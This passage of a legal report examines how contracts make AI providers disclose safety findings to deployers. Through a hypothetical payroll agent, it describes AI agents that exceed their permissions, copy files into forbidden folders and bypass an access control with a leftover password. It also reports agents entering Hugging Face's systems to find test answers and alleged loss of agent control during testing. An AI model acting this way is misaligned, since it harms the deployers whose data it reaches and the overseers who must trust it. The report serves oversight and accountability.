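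Google's and Microsoft's definitions also cover non-personal customer data, so theft of the price list would count. They do not otherwise cover the findings in the table, because a test result or a failed filter involves no customer data.

OpenAI promises to respond to a wider range of incidents than it promises to disclose. In the security measures attached to its agreement, it says it maintains a response plan for events that compromise the "confidentiality, availability, or integrity of the Services or Customer Data". A model that ignores its permissions arguably compromises the integrity of the service. But in the same paragraph OpenAI promises to notify customers only of personal data breaches. It could therefore investigate and close such an incident without having to tell any customer, unless it involved a personal data breach.

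Providers ask more of customers than they offer in return. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a customer to notify Anthropic promptly if the customer "believes" that someone has compromised its account, and allow Anthropic to suspend service if Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to the service. OpenAI can suspend service to stop use that "could reasonably result in" a credible risk of harm. These are sensible thresholds for acting before damage occurs. A customer that wants early warning can point out that the provider already uses them to protect itself.

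### Changes to the model and promises about quality

A clause requiring notice of updates may not require disclosure of faults. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI must email the customer if an update "materially reduces" the functionality of the service, and the customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. Because the clause applies only when the service can do less, it would not cover an update that makes the model faster but more likely to exceed its permissions, or a fault that has been there from the start. If OpenAI fixed the stray copies by removing the model's access to folders, the customer would receive notice of the lost feature, perhaps without an explanation.

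OpenAI also warrants that its services will conform "in all material respects" with its documentation. If the documentation states that the model writes only to folders the customer has authorised, a known tendency to write elsewhere may breach the warranty, in which case the bureau would have a claim even without a clause on incidents. But the warranty does not oblige OpenAI to disclose the discrepancy, and the company could argue that 3 faults in 2,000 sessions are not material. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such warranty. Anthropic warrants that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules, but otherwise provides the service "as is".

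Providers promise the least about preview versions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude all warranties for beta services, including any warranty that content will be secure. A bureau that moved its nightly run to a preview model for better accuracy would probably lose most of its claims if something went wrong.

The same service terms, last updated on 13 November 2026, make the customer responsible for the actions of "dots", an OpenAI product, and related agentic features. The customer must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This is reasonable, because only the customer knows what access it has granted and what damage an error would do. However, oversight depends on knowing how the agent tends to fail. If OpenAI knows of a failure that appears only in long sessions and the bureau does not, the bureau will probably check short sessions as often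 as long ones.

### What a provider risks by staying silent

Suppose the bureau pays OpenAI $120,000 a year, and OpenAI fails to report a leak that it has a duty to disclose. The delay costs the bureau $15 million. OpenAI's 2025 agreement limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so the bureau could recover at most 0.8% of its loss. Anthropic's standard limit is also twelve months' fees.

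The exceptions to OpenAI's limits on liability matter more than the limits themselves. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a customer that could prove OpenAI deliberately withheld a required notice might recover in full. The agreement also lets customers claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, if OpenAI breaches its security measures. Those measures include a promise to notify customers of personal data breaches, so a customer should be able to claim indirect losses for a missed notice, though still within the cap.

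Anthropic's terms contain no exception for wilful misconduct, and they exclude indirect losses and the cost of buying a substitute service. California law governs both companies' contracts with most customers outside Europe, and the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. But the court did not extend this rule to a breach of contract that violates no independent legal duty. Anthropic's liability cap could therefore still apply if the company deliberately failed to send a notice that only the contract required.

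Enforcement is also slow. Under the 2025 agreement, a customer and OpenAI must try to settle a dispute informally for up to 60 days before going to arbitration. Anthropic's informal period is 45 days. Anthropic's terms let a customer ask a court for an order in the meantime, which could include an order to hand over information. OpenAI's exception for court orders covers only misuse of the services and infringement of intellectual property.

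A customer may also find it expensive to act on what it learns. It can end Anthropic's standard terms at any time by giving notice, but under OpenAI's, a customer that has committed to a minimum spend generally still owes that amount unless it terminates because OpenAI failed to correct a material breach. If the bureau heard about the stray copies and stopped using the model, it could still have to pay for it.

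### Confidentiality in both directions

Providers sometimes cite the confidentiality they owe customers as a reason not to describe an incident. Both OpenAI and Anthropic treat customers' inputs and outputs as confidential, so neither could send the bureau a transcript from another payroll company. But a provider can report that its model copies files into forbidden folders in long sessions without revealing where it saw this happen.

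Confidentiality can also stop a deployer from passing on a warning. If OpenAI marks a notice as confidential, the bureau may share it only with affiliates, staff, contractors and agents who need to know, unless the law requires disclosure. That excludes the employers whose payroll the bureau runs, so they might have to decide whether to change their procedures without knowing why the bureau changed its own. The restriction does not cover what the bureau discovers independently, so it can tell the employers about a stray copy it finds through its own logs.

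A customer can ask for permission to warn anyone whose data a flaw affects, as long as the warning leaves out the technical details until the provider has fixed the flaw.

### Phrases that decide who decides

Negotiated contracts sometimes do cover safety incidents, and their effect then depends on a few standard phrases. Suppose a clause covers faults found in testing. The provider's engineers first see the stray copies on 1 March 2027 and reproduce the fault on 8 March, and a committee considers whether it is serious on 22 March. The wording of the clause determines when the provider has to write to the bureau.

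| Trigger in the clause | When the duty would probably begin |
|---|---|
| Provider "has reason to believe" there is a fault | 1 March |
| Provider "becomes aware" of a fault | 1 March, or 8 March at the latest |
| A "confirmed" fault | 8 March, or 22 March if only the committee can confirm it |
| A fault that Provider "reasonably determines" to be serious | 22 March, if the committee so decides |
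| A fault that Provider considers serious "in its sole discretion" | 22 March, or never |
| A fault with a "material adverse effect" on Customer | Probably never, unless data leak |

**"In its sole discretion"** makes the provider's opinion the test, so the customer cannot win merely by showing that the opinion was wrong. OpenAI uses a similar phrase, "in its sole judgment", for deciding whether an update to its terms affects customers enough to need thirty days' notice. American courts imply a duty of good faith into contracts, but in California that duty rarely overrides a power the contract expressly grants. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), the state's Supreme Court let a landlord end a lease when its tenant asked to sublet, because the lease expressly allowed it, even though the landlord wanted the profit from the higher rent for itself.

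English law gives the weaker party more protection. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his contract denied his widow a death benefit if, "in the opinion of the Company", he had killed himself. BP decided that he had. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow by three votes to two, because a company that decides a question affecting both sides must do so rationally, on the relevant evidence. Irish law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts with customers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. English judgments carry weight in Irish courts but don't bind them. Even in an Irish court, a customer would need the provider's internal records to show how the provider reached its opinion.

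**"Reasonably determines"** lets an arbitrator ask whether a sensible company could have reached the same conclusion with the information the provider had. Several conclusions may be reasonable, so it isn't enough for the customer to show that it would have decided differently. Like the bureau's original clause, the phrase sets no deadline for the determination.

**"Material adverse effect"** comes from company takeovers, where it allows a buyer to withdraw if the target's business collapses before completion. Delaware's courts, which hear most of the important cases, require the effect to be large and to last for years rather than months. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the first case in which a Delaware court let a buyer withdraw on this ground, one of the effects was a regulatory problem expected to cost about a fifth of the company's value. A fifth of the payroll bureau's value would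 be $4 million, but its expected loss from the stray copies was $300,000, so the provider would not have to disclose them. Some contracts measure the effect on the provider's business, in which case hardly any customer's loss would count.

**"Confirmed"** has no settled legal meaning. It may mean confirmed to have happened, to have been caused by the model, or to have been serious, and the provider controls all three inquiries. Requiring confirmation can properly spare customers false alarms, but OpenAI officials have told Australia's parliament about the drawbacks of waiting to validate the facts. A clause can define confirmation as the moment an engineer reproduces the fault or finds it in a log.

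**"Becomes aware"** is the best of the common phrases for a customer, and it depends on a fact rather than an opinion. European data-protection authorities consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, after a short investigation if necessary. The law also generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, so a provider should not be able to claim it was unaware until its lawyers found out. Some contracts reverse this by counting only the "actual knowledge" of two or three named executives. "Becomes aware" also does not cover evidence in unread logs, so Anthropic would not have breached such a clause in the months before it searched its records.

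### Model clauses for buyers

Providers wrote the standard terms above, but several public bodies have published clauses written for buyers. The European Union's model clauses for public authorities, updated in 2025, have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, a supplier that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the clauses must immediately correct it and inform the authority.

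This differs from the providers' terms in two ways that would help the payroll bureau. A failure to conform triggers the duty, even if no data has leaked. The words "has reason to consider" also let the buyer argue from the supplier's test results, whatever the supplier concluded from them. The supplier's engineers may still see stray copies as ordinary imperfection, as they may under Article 20 of the AI Act. The buyer can reduce that risk by describing precisely what the system may and may not do, since the system must conform to that description.

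A private company can copy the clause, but it may have trouble getting a large provider to accept it. A city or ministry can make its clauses a condition of bidding, but a payroll bureau that spends $120,000 a year will probably be offered only the standard terms. The bureau may do better by asking a smaller software vendor, which wants its business more, to accept the duty to disclose instead.

### A checklist for an existing contract

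1. Identify the company that owes the promise, which may be a cloud service or software vendor and not the model's developer.
2. Collect the order form, main agreement, service terms, data processing addendum and security measures, with their dates, and check which prevails in a conflict.
3. Find every duty to notify and underline the event that triggers it. If the event is a breach affecting data, assume that it excludes test findings, failed safeguards and misbehaviour on your own systems.
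4. Look for words such as "material", "serious" or "likely to affect", and note whose interests they refer to.
5. Underline the verb that starts the clock. "Determines" and "confirmed" can delay a notice indefinitely unless the contract also limits the time for deciding.
6. Compare the provider's duty to notify you with your duty to notify it.
7. Test the clause against an event that worries you, with dates, and write down when you would hear about it.
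8. Work out the liability cap in money and compare it with your likely loss.
9. Check whether you may pass a notice on to your own customers, and whether you could stop paying if you stopped using the model.
10. Check the email address on the account. OpenAI's 2025 agreement treats a notice as given when OpenAI sends it there, even if the person who used to read that mailbox has left.
11. Find out how the provider can change the terms. Anthropic can update its standard terms 30 days after posting the change, so a negotiated duty needs a signed document that such updates cannot alter.

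## Drafting a clause that lets the deployer define what is material

The provider and the deployer each have only some of the facts, so a clause on materiality works best if the provider shares what it knows with the deployer before anyone has to agree on how important that information is. Drafters can arrange this in several ways, which leave the provider with more or less control.

### Six ways to assign the decision

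The table is ordered roughly from the most provider control to the least. Each sample follows the words "Provider will notify Customer of", except the last, which stands alone.

| Approach | Sample wording | Who is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's discretion | "any Finding that Provider, in its sole discretion, considers material" | Deployers with sensitive data |
| Reasonable provider | "any Finding that a reasonable provider of similar services would consider material" | Deployers, and providers that dislike review with hindsight |
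| Reasonable deployer | "any Finding that a reasonable organisation in Customer's position, using the Service as Schedule 1 describes, would consider important in deciding whether or how to use it" | Providers with many different customers |
| Objective triggers | "any event in which a model reads, changes or sends data outside its permissions" | The provider's research teams |
| Everything in a class | "every Finding about access controls, whatever its severity. Customer alone decides whether a Finding is material to it" | Providers, and some deployers' own managers |
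| Independent expert | "Provider will send every Finding to the Expert within 72 hours. The Expert will decide within two business days whether Customer must receive it" | Providers that do not want an outsider to see their failures, and deployers that would share the bill |

Leaving the decision to the provider takes little effort and can be sensible, since a customer such as the florist gains little from notices and the provider can apply one internal standard to all its customers. It does not suit the payroll bureau, because the provider would not breach the contract if it honestly misjudged whether an incident was material.

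A reasonable-provider standard lets an arbitrator overrule a judgement that no competent company would have made. But what counts as reasonable depends on what other providers do. If most of them hold cases back until they can report several together, as OpenAI often did, a provider that waits months to report a fault meets the standard.

The reasonable-deployer standard is the Supreme Court's test from *TSC* with the customer in place of the shareholder. The provider still applies it first, and will apply it badly if it doesn't know how the customer uses the model, so the customer describes its use in Schedule 1. The bureau would write that the model processes employees' bank details unattended in long sessions. A provider with 10,000 customers will object that it cannot read 10,000 schedules every time a test fails. It could sort customers by a few features, such as whether the model runs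 unattended and what data it can reach, but this would miss some unusual uses.

Objective triggers are easy to check, but a list of them will miss behaviour the drafter did not foresee. A list of unauthorised reads and writes, for example, would not cover a model that stays within its permissions and pays the same invoice twice. The provider's researchers may also object, because they provoke bad behaviour on purpose and do not want to report routine test results.

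A clause requiring notice of everything in a class covers more than a trigger list, because it includes a worrying trend or a weak safeguard before any listed event has happened. The deployer then judges what is important using facts that only it has. The drawbacks are that the deployer may receive many notices and needs skill to read them, and a small deployer may employ nobody who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. Its managers may also not want the notices, because a deployer that receives a warning, does nothing and then loses its clients' data is in a worse legal position than if it had never known.

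An independent expert helps a deployer that has no engineers, and keeps technical details away from thousands of customers. Many contracts send technical disputes to an expert, but only after the parties disagree, and a deployer cannot dispute a finding it doesn't know about. The expert therefore has to see findings before the deployer does. This delays every notice by days, and an expert who depends on one provider for income may come to share its view of what is minor.

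Three existing sets of rules, for personal data, banks and financial firms' computer systems, have already had to settle parts of this problem.

### Data breaches: the processor reports, the controller judges

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on its behalf. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. Under the EU data-protection authorities' joint guidelines on breach notification, the processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred, not assess its risk, before notifying the controller. The controller then judges the risk and must tell its national authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms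 at risk.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI provider to draft letters, and a fault sends one patient's letter to another customer. The provider sees one page among millions, but the hospital can see that the letter contains an HIV diagnosis. The hospital's 72 hours to report the breach begin when the provider tells it, because the authorities in principle treat a controller as aware from that moment. A payroll bureau that works for other employers is normally a processor itself, so the provider warns the bureau, which then warns each employer.

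Several details of this system are worth copying into a clause on safety findings. A company can immediately report what it knows and send the rest in phases. The authorities do not penalise a company for reporting something that turns out not to be a breach. They also accept a single "bundled" report of several similar breaches within a short period.

However, the duty sets no deadline in hours for the processor and, like the AI providers' standard clauses, does not cover test findings.

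The rules for controllers may soon change. The European Commission wants to give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to report breaches to authorities, and to focus on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states' governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Under that position, a controller would report only a breach "likely to result in a high risk" to people, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the Parliament cannot start until it agrees its own position, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

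None of these summaries mentions a change to the processor's duty, so the hospital would probably still hear about the letter, even if it no longer had to tell the authority. But if a contract sets its deadline by reference to Article 33, that deadline could get longer without either party agreeing to it. It is safer to write the number of hours into the contract.

### Bank service providers: four hours of disruption

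Since May 2022, federal rules have required companies that provide American banks with services such as payments and account records to warn them about serious computer failures. A provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services for four or more hours, or is reasonably likely to do so. The bank then decides whether the incident is serious enough to report to its own regulator. If it is, the bank must report it within 36 hours of making that decision.

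The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), explains that a service provider does not have to assess how badly an incident affects a particular bank, because it may not be able to tell.

The four hours measure the length of the disruption, not the time allowed for the notice. If a provider's system fails at 9 a.m. and its engineers conclude at 9.30 that repairs will take until 3 p.m., the provider should write to the banks straight away.

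The regulators' first draft was stricter, requiring notice "immediately" after an incident that the provider "believes in good faith could" disrupt services for four hours. Commenters called the good-faith standard unclear and warned of too many notices. The final rule replaced "believes in good faith" with "determines" and "could" with "reasonably likely". It also covers only incidents that cause actual harm to a system or its data, which excludes near misses that cause no such harm. The regulators said that "determines" would give a provider time to assess how material the disruption was. A deployer should avoid giving the provider that discretion, so a drafter can use the rule's four-hour threshold and leave out "determines".

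The four-hour threshold also suits outages better than misbehaviour, because an AI agent that stays online but occasionally exceeds its permissions might never disrupt a bank's services for that long. Downtime does work as a trigger when a safeguard fails, since a provider can easily measure how long a filter was off.

The rule's delivery arrangements are better than those in most AI contracts. The notice goes to a contact the bank has chosen, or to the chief executive and the chief information officer if the bank has not named one. OpenAI's overlooked email about Medicare would have reached someone sooner under this rule. The rule also exempts scheduled maintenance that the provider announced in advance, unless it overruns the announced plan.

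The law firm Troutman (2021) expected the rule to have a limited effect because most service contracts already required notice, often for less serious incidents than the rule covered. Banks had negotiated better terms than the regulators later required.

### DORA: numbers instead of adjectives

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents to their supervisors. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" largely in numbers. An incident is major if it affects critical services, such as systems that support an important function of the firm, and meets at least two of the six thresholds below.

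| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of financial counterparts, more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions, or any client the firm has identified as especially relevant |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or likely regulatory breaches or loss of important clients |
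| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for a service supporting a critical function |
| Geography | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | An effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, before any money the firm recovers |

An intrusion is major on its own if it is successful, malicious and unauthorised, may lead to data losses, and affects critical services. A deployer that copies this trigger should delete "malicious", because a provider could spend weeks arguing about whether software can be malicious. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems, for example, were looking for test answers.

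Suppose a bank has 50,000 clients using its app, and a fault in a critical system shuts out 4,000 of them on and off for 26 hours. The fault passes the threshold for duration but not the one for clients affected, because it affects only 8% of them. If it passes no other threshold, it is not major. Three months later the same fault shuts out a different 4,000 clients for 26 hours. DORA treats incidents as one if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. The bank has now shut out 16% of its clients, so it must report. Most firms have to check for such patterns every month. A firm that split one problem into several tickets, like the payroll provider with its 17 stray copies, would have to count them as one.

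Numerical thresholds still leave room for judgement. A firm that can't count the affected clients may estimate the number, and it decides for itself what the "apparent" cause was. DORA also leaves the first classification to the firm that had the incident. Its percentage thresholds scale with the firm, but its €100,000 threshold does not, and that sum is trivial for a large bank and serious for a payroll bureau. An AI contract can instead set the figure at, say, 1% of the deployer's yearly revenue. Reporting near misses remains voluntary under DORA. A firm *may* report a significant cyber threat, and a threat is significant only if it has a high probability of materialising.

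A separate standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), covers the timing and content of reports. Firms send an initial notification, then an intermediate report and a final report.

### A sample clause

The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, written by a group of mostly lawyers and reflecting the law in October 2024, offer a starting point. They copy the AI Act's four outcomes for a "serious incident" and add the optional phrase "actual or reasonably suspected" and a space for events specific to the customer's use. Each party must notify the other once it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. The provider must also give the customer a copy of any report to the authorities that concerns the customer's use.

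The list specific to the customer's use is the most valuable part, because the outcomes in the AI Act all involve harm. But the duty to notify still begins only once there is a view on causation, which weakens the reference to suspicion. The draft below starts the notice period earlier and lets the deployer judge importance. The parties would adjust the numbers and put the clause in the signed order form. The contract's definition of "Finding" should include test results that caused no harm.

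1. *Models covered.* This clause covers every model version that Customer uses or has used in the past 12 months. A Finding about any other version, released or not, also counts unless Provider has tested Customer's version and found no sign of the same behaviour.
2. *Triggers.* Provider must notify Customer if, in testing, training, internal use or any customer's use, a model:
   - reads, changes, copies, sends or deletes data outside its permissions;
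   - bypasses an access control, or tries to;
   - reaches a network or outside system that it has no authority to use;
   - alters, deletes or falsifies a record of its own actions; or
   - continues a task after a valid instruction to stop.

Provider must also notify Customer if a safeguard listed in Schedule 2 fails for four hours or more. Provider must notify Customer of any other Finding that a reasonable organisation in Customer's position, using the Service as Schedule 1 describes, would consider important in deciding whether or how to use it. Provider need not report an act that its own test instructions told the model to perform.
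3. *Clock.* Provider must send the first notice within 72 hours after any of its employees or contractors has reason to suspect an event or Finding covered by paragraph 2, or within 24 hours if it involves Customer's data or systems. Provider may not wait until it has classified the event, found its cause or taken legal advice. An automated alert counts as read 24 hours after Provider's systems generate it.
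4. *Reports.* The first notice must state the model version, what the model did, the dates of the event and its discovery, the number of occurrences, the number of sessions examined and any precaution Customer can take. Missing information does not excuse a late notice. Provider must send an update every 14 days and a final report 30 days after finishing its analysis or 90 days after the first notice, whichever is earlier. Provider may correct or withdraw a notice at any time.
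5. *Linked events.* Provider must treat events with the same apparent cause as one, send one notice for them and give the running total in each update. If a trigger depends on size or duration, Provider must add together linked events from the past six months.
6. *Customer's decision.* Customer alone decides, in good faith, whether a Finding is material to it. If it is, Customer may stop using the affected version at once and owes no fees for that version, including under any minimum commitment, until Provider corrects the fault or supplies a suitable unaffected version. If Provider does neither within 30 days, Customer may terminate.
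7. *Duties after notice.* Provider must answer reasonable questions within two business days and keep the relevant logs for two years.
8. *Confidentiality.* Customer must keep secret any detail that would help someone exploit the fault until Provider corrects it or 90 days pass, whichever comes first. Customer may at any time tell its clients, regulators, insurers and advisers what the model did and what precautions to take.
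9. *Remedies.* A notice is not an admission of fault. If Provider misses a deadline for a first notice, Customer may terminate, recover prepaid fees and claim $10,000. Provider's liability for losses that a timely notice would have prevented is limited to five times the yearly fees, or unlimited if Provider knowingly withheld the notice.

Paragraph 1 covers unreleased models. Without it, a provider could find a fault in next month's version and say nothing to customers using this month's, although the two may share most of their training. The provider can avoid sending such a notice by testing the customer's version, which is useful anyway.

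Providers will probably object most to the word "suspect" in paragraph 3, because someone at a large provider suspects a problem every day. A drafter can compromise by requiring a written record of the suspicion, such as a ticket, an alert or a message to a colleague. The parties can then date the suspicion from the provider's own files. Replacing "suspect" with "confirm" would be a much larger concession.

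Providers can fairly object that, under paragraph 6, a customer that regrets its minimum commitment could receive a notice about a trivial fault, declare it material and stop paying. Paragraph 6 limits this risk by requiring the customer to act in good faith and by resuming its fees as soon as it has a version that works.

The fixed sum in paragraph 9 is small, but it gives the provider a financial reason to disclose. If a confidential message costs $5,000, a provider that cares only about money will send it when the chance of being caught withholding it is above 50%. A fixed sum of $50,000 would lower that threshold to 10%. California courts generally enforce a fixed sum in a business contract unless it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, and $50,000 would be harder to justify for a customer that pays $120,000 a year. The higher cap would cover $600,000 of the bureau's $15 million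 loss, or 4%, compared with 0.8% under OpenAI's 2025 terms. The right to stop using the model the same day is worth far more to the bureau because it can prevent the loss.

### One finding under three clauses

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a provider's engineers are testing the agent that the payroll bureau uses and see that it bypassed an access control in 3 of 1,000 runs. They finish their analysis at 10 a.m. on Thursday 15 April and find that the agent had reused a password left in a temporary file. The bureau runs 200 sessions a night, so at the rate seen in the tests it should expect 0.6 bypasses a night.

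The table compares three clauses, each allowing 72 hours for notice. The first requires notice when the provider determines in its sole discretion that a finding is material. The second requires it when the provider becomes aware of a finding that a reasonable deployer in the bureau's position would consider important. The third is the sample clause.

| Clause | When the 72 hours start | Notice due | Bypasses to expect at the bureau before notice |
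|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's discretion | 15 April, if the provider then decides the finding is material | 18 April, or never | About 29, or more |
| Reasonable deployer | 1 March on the bureau's reading, 15 April on the provider's | 4 March or 18 April | About 2, or about 29 |
| 72-hour trigger list | 1 March | 4 March | About 2 |

Under the first clause, the provider may well decide that the finding is minor, since the fault is rare and easy to fix. The bureau would then hear nothing, and the provider would not be in breach.

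The second clause gives the bureau a good case but not necessarily an early warning. The provider would say it could not know whether the finding was important until it understood the cause. The bureau would answer that any company whose agent handles bank details would want to know on 1 March that the agent could get past an access control. An arbitrator would probably agree with the bureau, but only after the bureau had learned of the fault some other way and paid to bring the claim.

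Under the trigger list the provider has little to argue about, because the agent bypassed an access control and an engineer saw it. The provider could claim that the test instructions called for the bypass, but checking them would settle that. In its first notice, it might say only that the version got past an access control in 3 of 1,000 runs, that the cause is unknown, and that customers should remove passwords from any folder the agent can reach. The bureau could remove them before the next night's run.

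These figures are rough. Three bypasses in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 0.06% to 0.87%, so the bureau's 9,600 sessions before 18 April might produce from 6 to 84 bypasses. The bureau's systems also differ from the test and may contain no stray passwords. The early notice could be a false alarm too. If the engineers had found on 15 April that a faulty test had caused all three bypasses, the bureau might have spent six weeks checking the agent's work by hand unnecessarily. Under the trigger list, the bureau decides whether to risk the unnecessary work or keep running the agent unchecked.

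### Objections and replies

Too many notices would defeat the purpose. If each costs the bureau $2,000 to handle, 50 a year would cost $100,000, nearly as much as it pays for the model. The parties can reduce the number by limiting notices to one per fault and triggers to functions the customer uses. For example, a bureau whose agent has no internet access can drop the trigger about outside networks. The provider can also use a standard format so that software can sort the notices and staff read only those about the bureau's version and tools. After six months, the parties could review the list and delete the triggers that produced nothing useful. It is unknown how many notices an AI provider would send under such a clause. The banking regulators estimated that about 150 incidents a year would be serious enough for banks to report, among roughly 5,000 depository institutions. But that estimate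 uses a much higher threshold than the sample clause and excludes notices from service providers to banks.

The risk of leaking a vulnerability is a stronger reason for caution. Suppose each customer has a 0.1% chance of leaking a notice while the fault is open. If the provider writes to 50 customers, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 95%. If it writes to 10,000, a leak is almost certain. A confidentiality clause will not change that much, so a provider with many customers should write the first notice as if attackers will read it. The notice can describe the behaviour and the precaution without the method. In the example, "restrict the agent to folders without credentials or bank details" reveals less than "remove passwords from folders the agent can reach" and protects the bureau nearly as well. If even the precaution would reveal the flaw, the provider could suspend the affected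 function for everyone and explain later.

A duty to disclose test findings might also discourage testing. If an agent has a true fault rate of 0.3%, a provider that runs 1,000 tests has a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 100 tests, the chance falls to 26%, and the provider would have less to report. The sample clause reduces the incentive to cut testing, because a notice is not an admission and the provider owes the fixed sum only if it fails to give notice. Some incentive remains, because the provider can still lose fees while a customer stops using the model after a notice. The contract can also require a minimum amount of testing, such as 1,000 long sessions on each new version before release, and require every report to state the number of sessions. This would be no extra burden for a provider that already tests that much.

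Small customers may be unable to get a clause like this. When the banking regulators wrote their rule, a commenter warned that community banks may have little power in negotiations with their suppliers. The regulators responded by imposing a duty that applies whatever the contract says. No comparable law protects the customers of AI providers, so they have to find bargaining power elsewhere.

One way for small deployers to get such a clause is to buy together. If 40 payroll bureaus each spend $120,000 a year, they can offer a provider $4.8 million a year and negotiate one clause through their trade association. They can also share an engineer to read the notices, which at $150,000 a year would cost each bureau $3,750. Competition law generally allows small firms to buy jointly, but the bureaus should not use the group to share the prices they charge their own clients, and should take legal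 advice if together they make up much of the market. A software vendor that serves many bureaus could negotiate for them instead, as long as its contracts oblige it to pass the notices on.

A bureau acting alone can ask for parity, meaning that if the provider tells any other customer about a finding in a version the bureau uses, it must tell the bureau at the same time. This takes the provider little extra work, because it has already written the notice, and the bureau benefits from terms that a large bank negotiated. Parity fails if no larger customer has such terms, or if the provider writes each notice so narrowly that it applies to only one customer.

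If the provider will accept only one change to its standard contract, the bureau should ask for the first two triggers, which cover permissions and access controls, with notice due within 72 hours of suspicion. It can give up the fixed sum and the higher cap to get them.

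## Audit rights and other checks on the provider's classification

A deployer that gets every trigger in the sample clause into its contract still sees only the notices that the provider sends. If the payroll bureau hears nothing for a year, the provider may have had nothing to report, or its engineers may have decided that each finding fell outside the clause. Suppose that half of all providers have a notifiable finding in a given year, and that 40% of those wrongly class it as minor. Out of 100 providers, 50 have nothing to report, 30 send a notice and 20 wrongly stay silent. If the bureau hears nothing, its provider is one of the 70 that sent no notice, and there is a 29% chance that it withheld a notifiable finding. A better definition of "material" might lower the 40%, but the bureau could not tell whether it had.

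An audit right lets the bureau, or someone it trusts, look at the findings that the provider classed as immaterial. The bureau may already have a limited right of this kind. European data-protection law requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to allow audits, but only of how it meets its data-protection duties. A test in which a model got past an access control around dummy files would fall outside such an audit.

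### Terms of a useful audit right

These paragraphs continue the sample clause and use its definitions.

10. *Log.* Provider must enter every Finding in a log within 72 hours after anyone first records it in any form. Each entry must state the model version, what the model did, the dates of the event and its discovery, the number of occurrences, whether Provider notified Customer, the reason, and who decided. Provider may add to an entry but may not delete or overwrite it.
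11. *Retention.* Provider must keep each entry for five years, and the transcripts and monitoring records behind it for two.
12. *Access.* Once a year, and again within 30 days after Provider misses a deadline for a first notice, an Auditor may:
   - draw a random sample from the log and read the records behind each entry;
   - compare the log with Provider's tickets, monitoring alerts and session counts;
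   - plant test events and check whether they reach the log; and
   - interview in private anyone who helped to classify a Finding.
13. *Decision.* The Auditor decides whether paragraph 2 required a notice. If it did, Provider must send the notice within 24 hours.
14. *Report.* The Auditor must tell Customer how many entries the log holds, how many it checked, how many Provider had misclassified, and which requests Provider refused. It must keep other customers' data and unrepaired weaknesses secret.
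15. *Appointment and cost.* The customers that take part choose the Auditor together, and Provider may object only to a conflict of interest or a security risk. The customers share the cost, unless Provider misclassified more than 2% of the sample, in which case Provider pays.

The log matters most, because without it the auditor has nothing to sample. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has similarly asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, deep investigations of the worst. A provider will object that a list of every weakness in its models would be valuable to thieves and to lawyers suing it. It can reduce the risk of theft by letting the auditor read the log only on its premises. The legal risk is harder to remove, although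 a log that records honest reasons can also help the provider show that it made a wrong decision in good faith.

Transcripts of customers' sessions contain personal data, which the provider often has a duty to delete, so the parties may have to accept shorter retention periods or edited extracts for these transcripts. No similar duty prevents a provider from keeping the transcripts of its own tests.

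The contract should also specify what happens if the provider refuses access. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. His complaint describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those cases. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office, and no court has tested the allegations. A payroll bureau has far less power than a state, so its contract should list the records it wants and allow it to stop paying if the auditor does not get them.

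Few small customers could afford an audit alone. If an auditor charges $300 an hour and needs half an hour for each of 299 entries, reading them costs about $45,000. Interviews and planted tests might double that to $90,000, three quarters of what the bureau pays for the model in a year. If 40 bureaus shared the audit, each would pay $2,250. European rules for financial firms already let several customers of one technology supplier pool their audits. The supplier also benefits, because it receives one visit instead of 40.

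A pooled auditor cannot easily apply 40 different definitions of materiality. It could sort the customers into a few groups, by whether the model runs unattended and what data it can reach, and apply each group's strictest definition. Each group would then receive some notices that only its most cautious member wanted.

### How many entries to check

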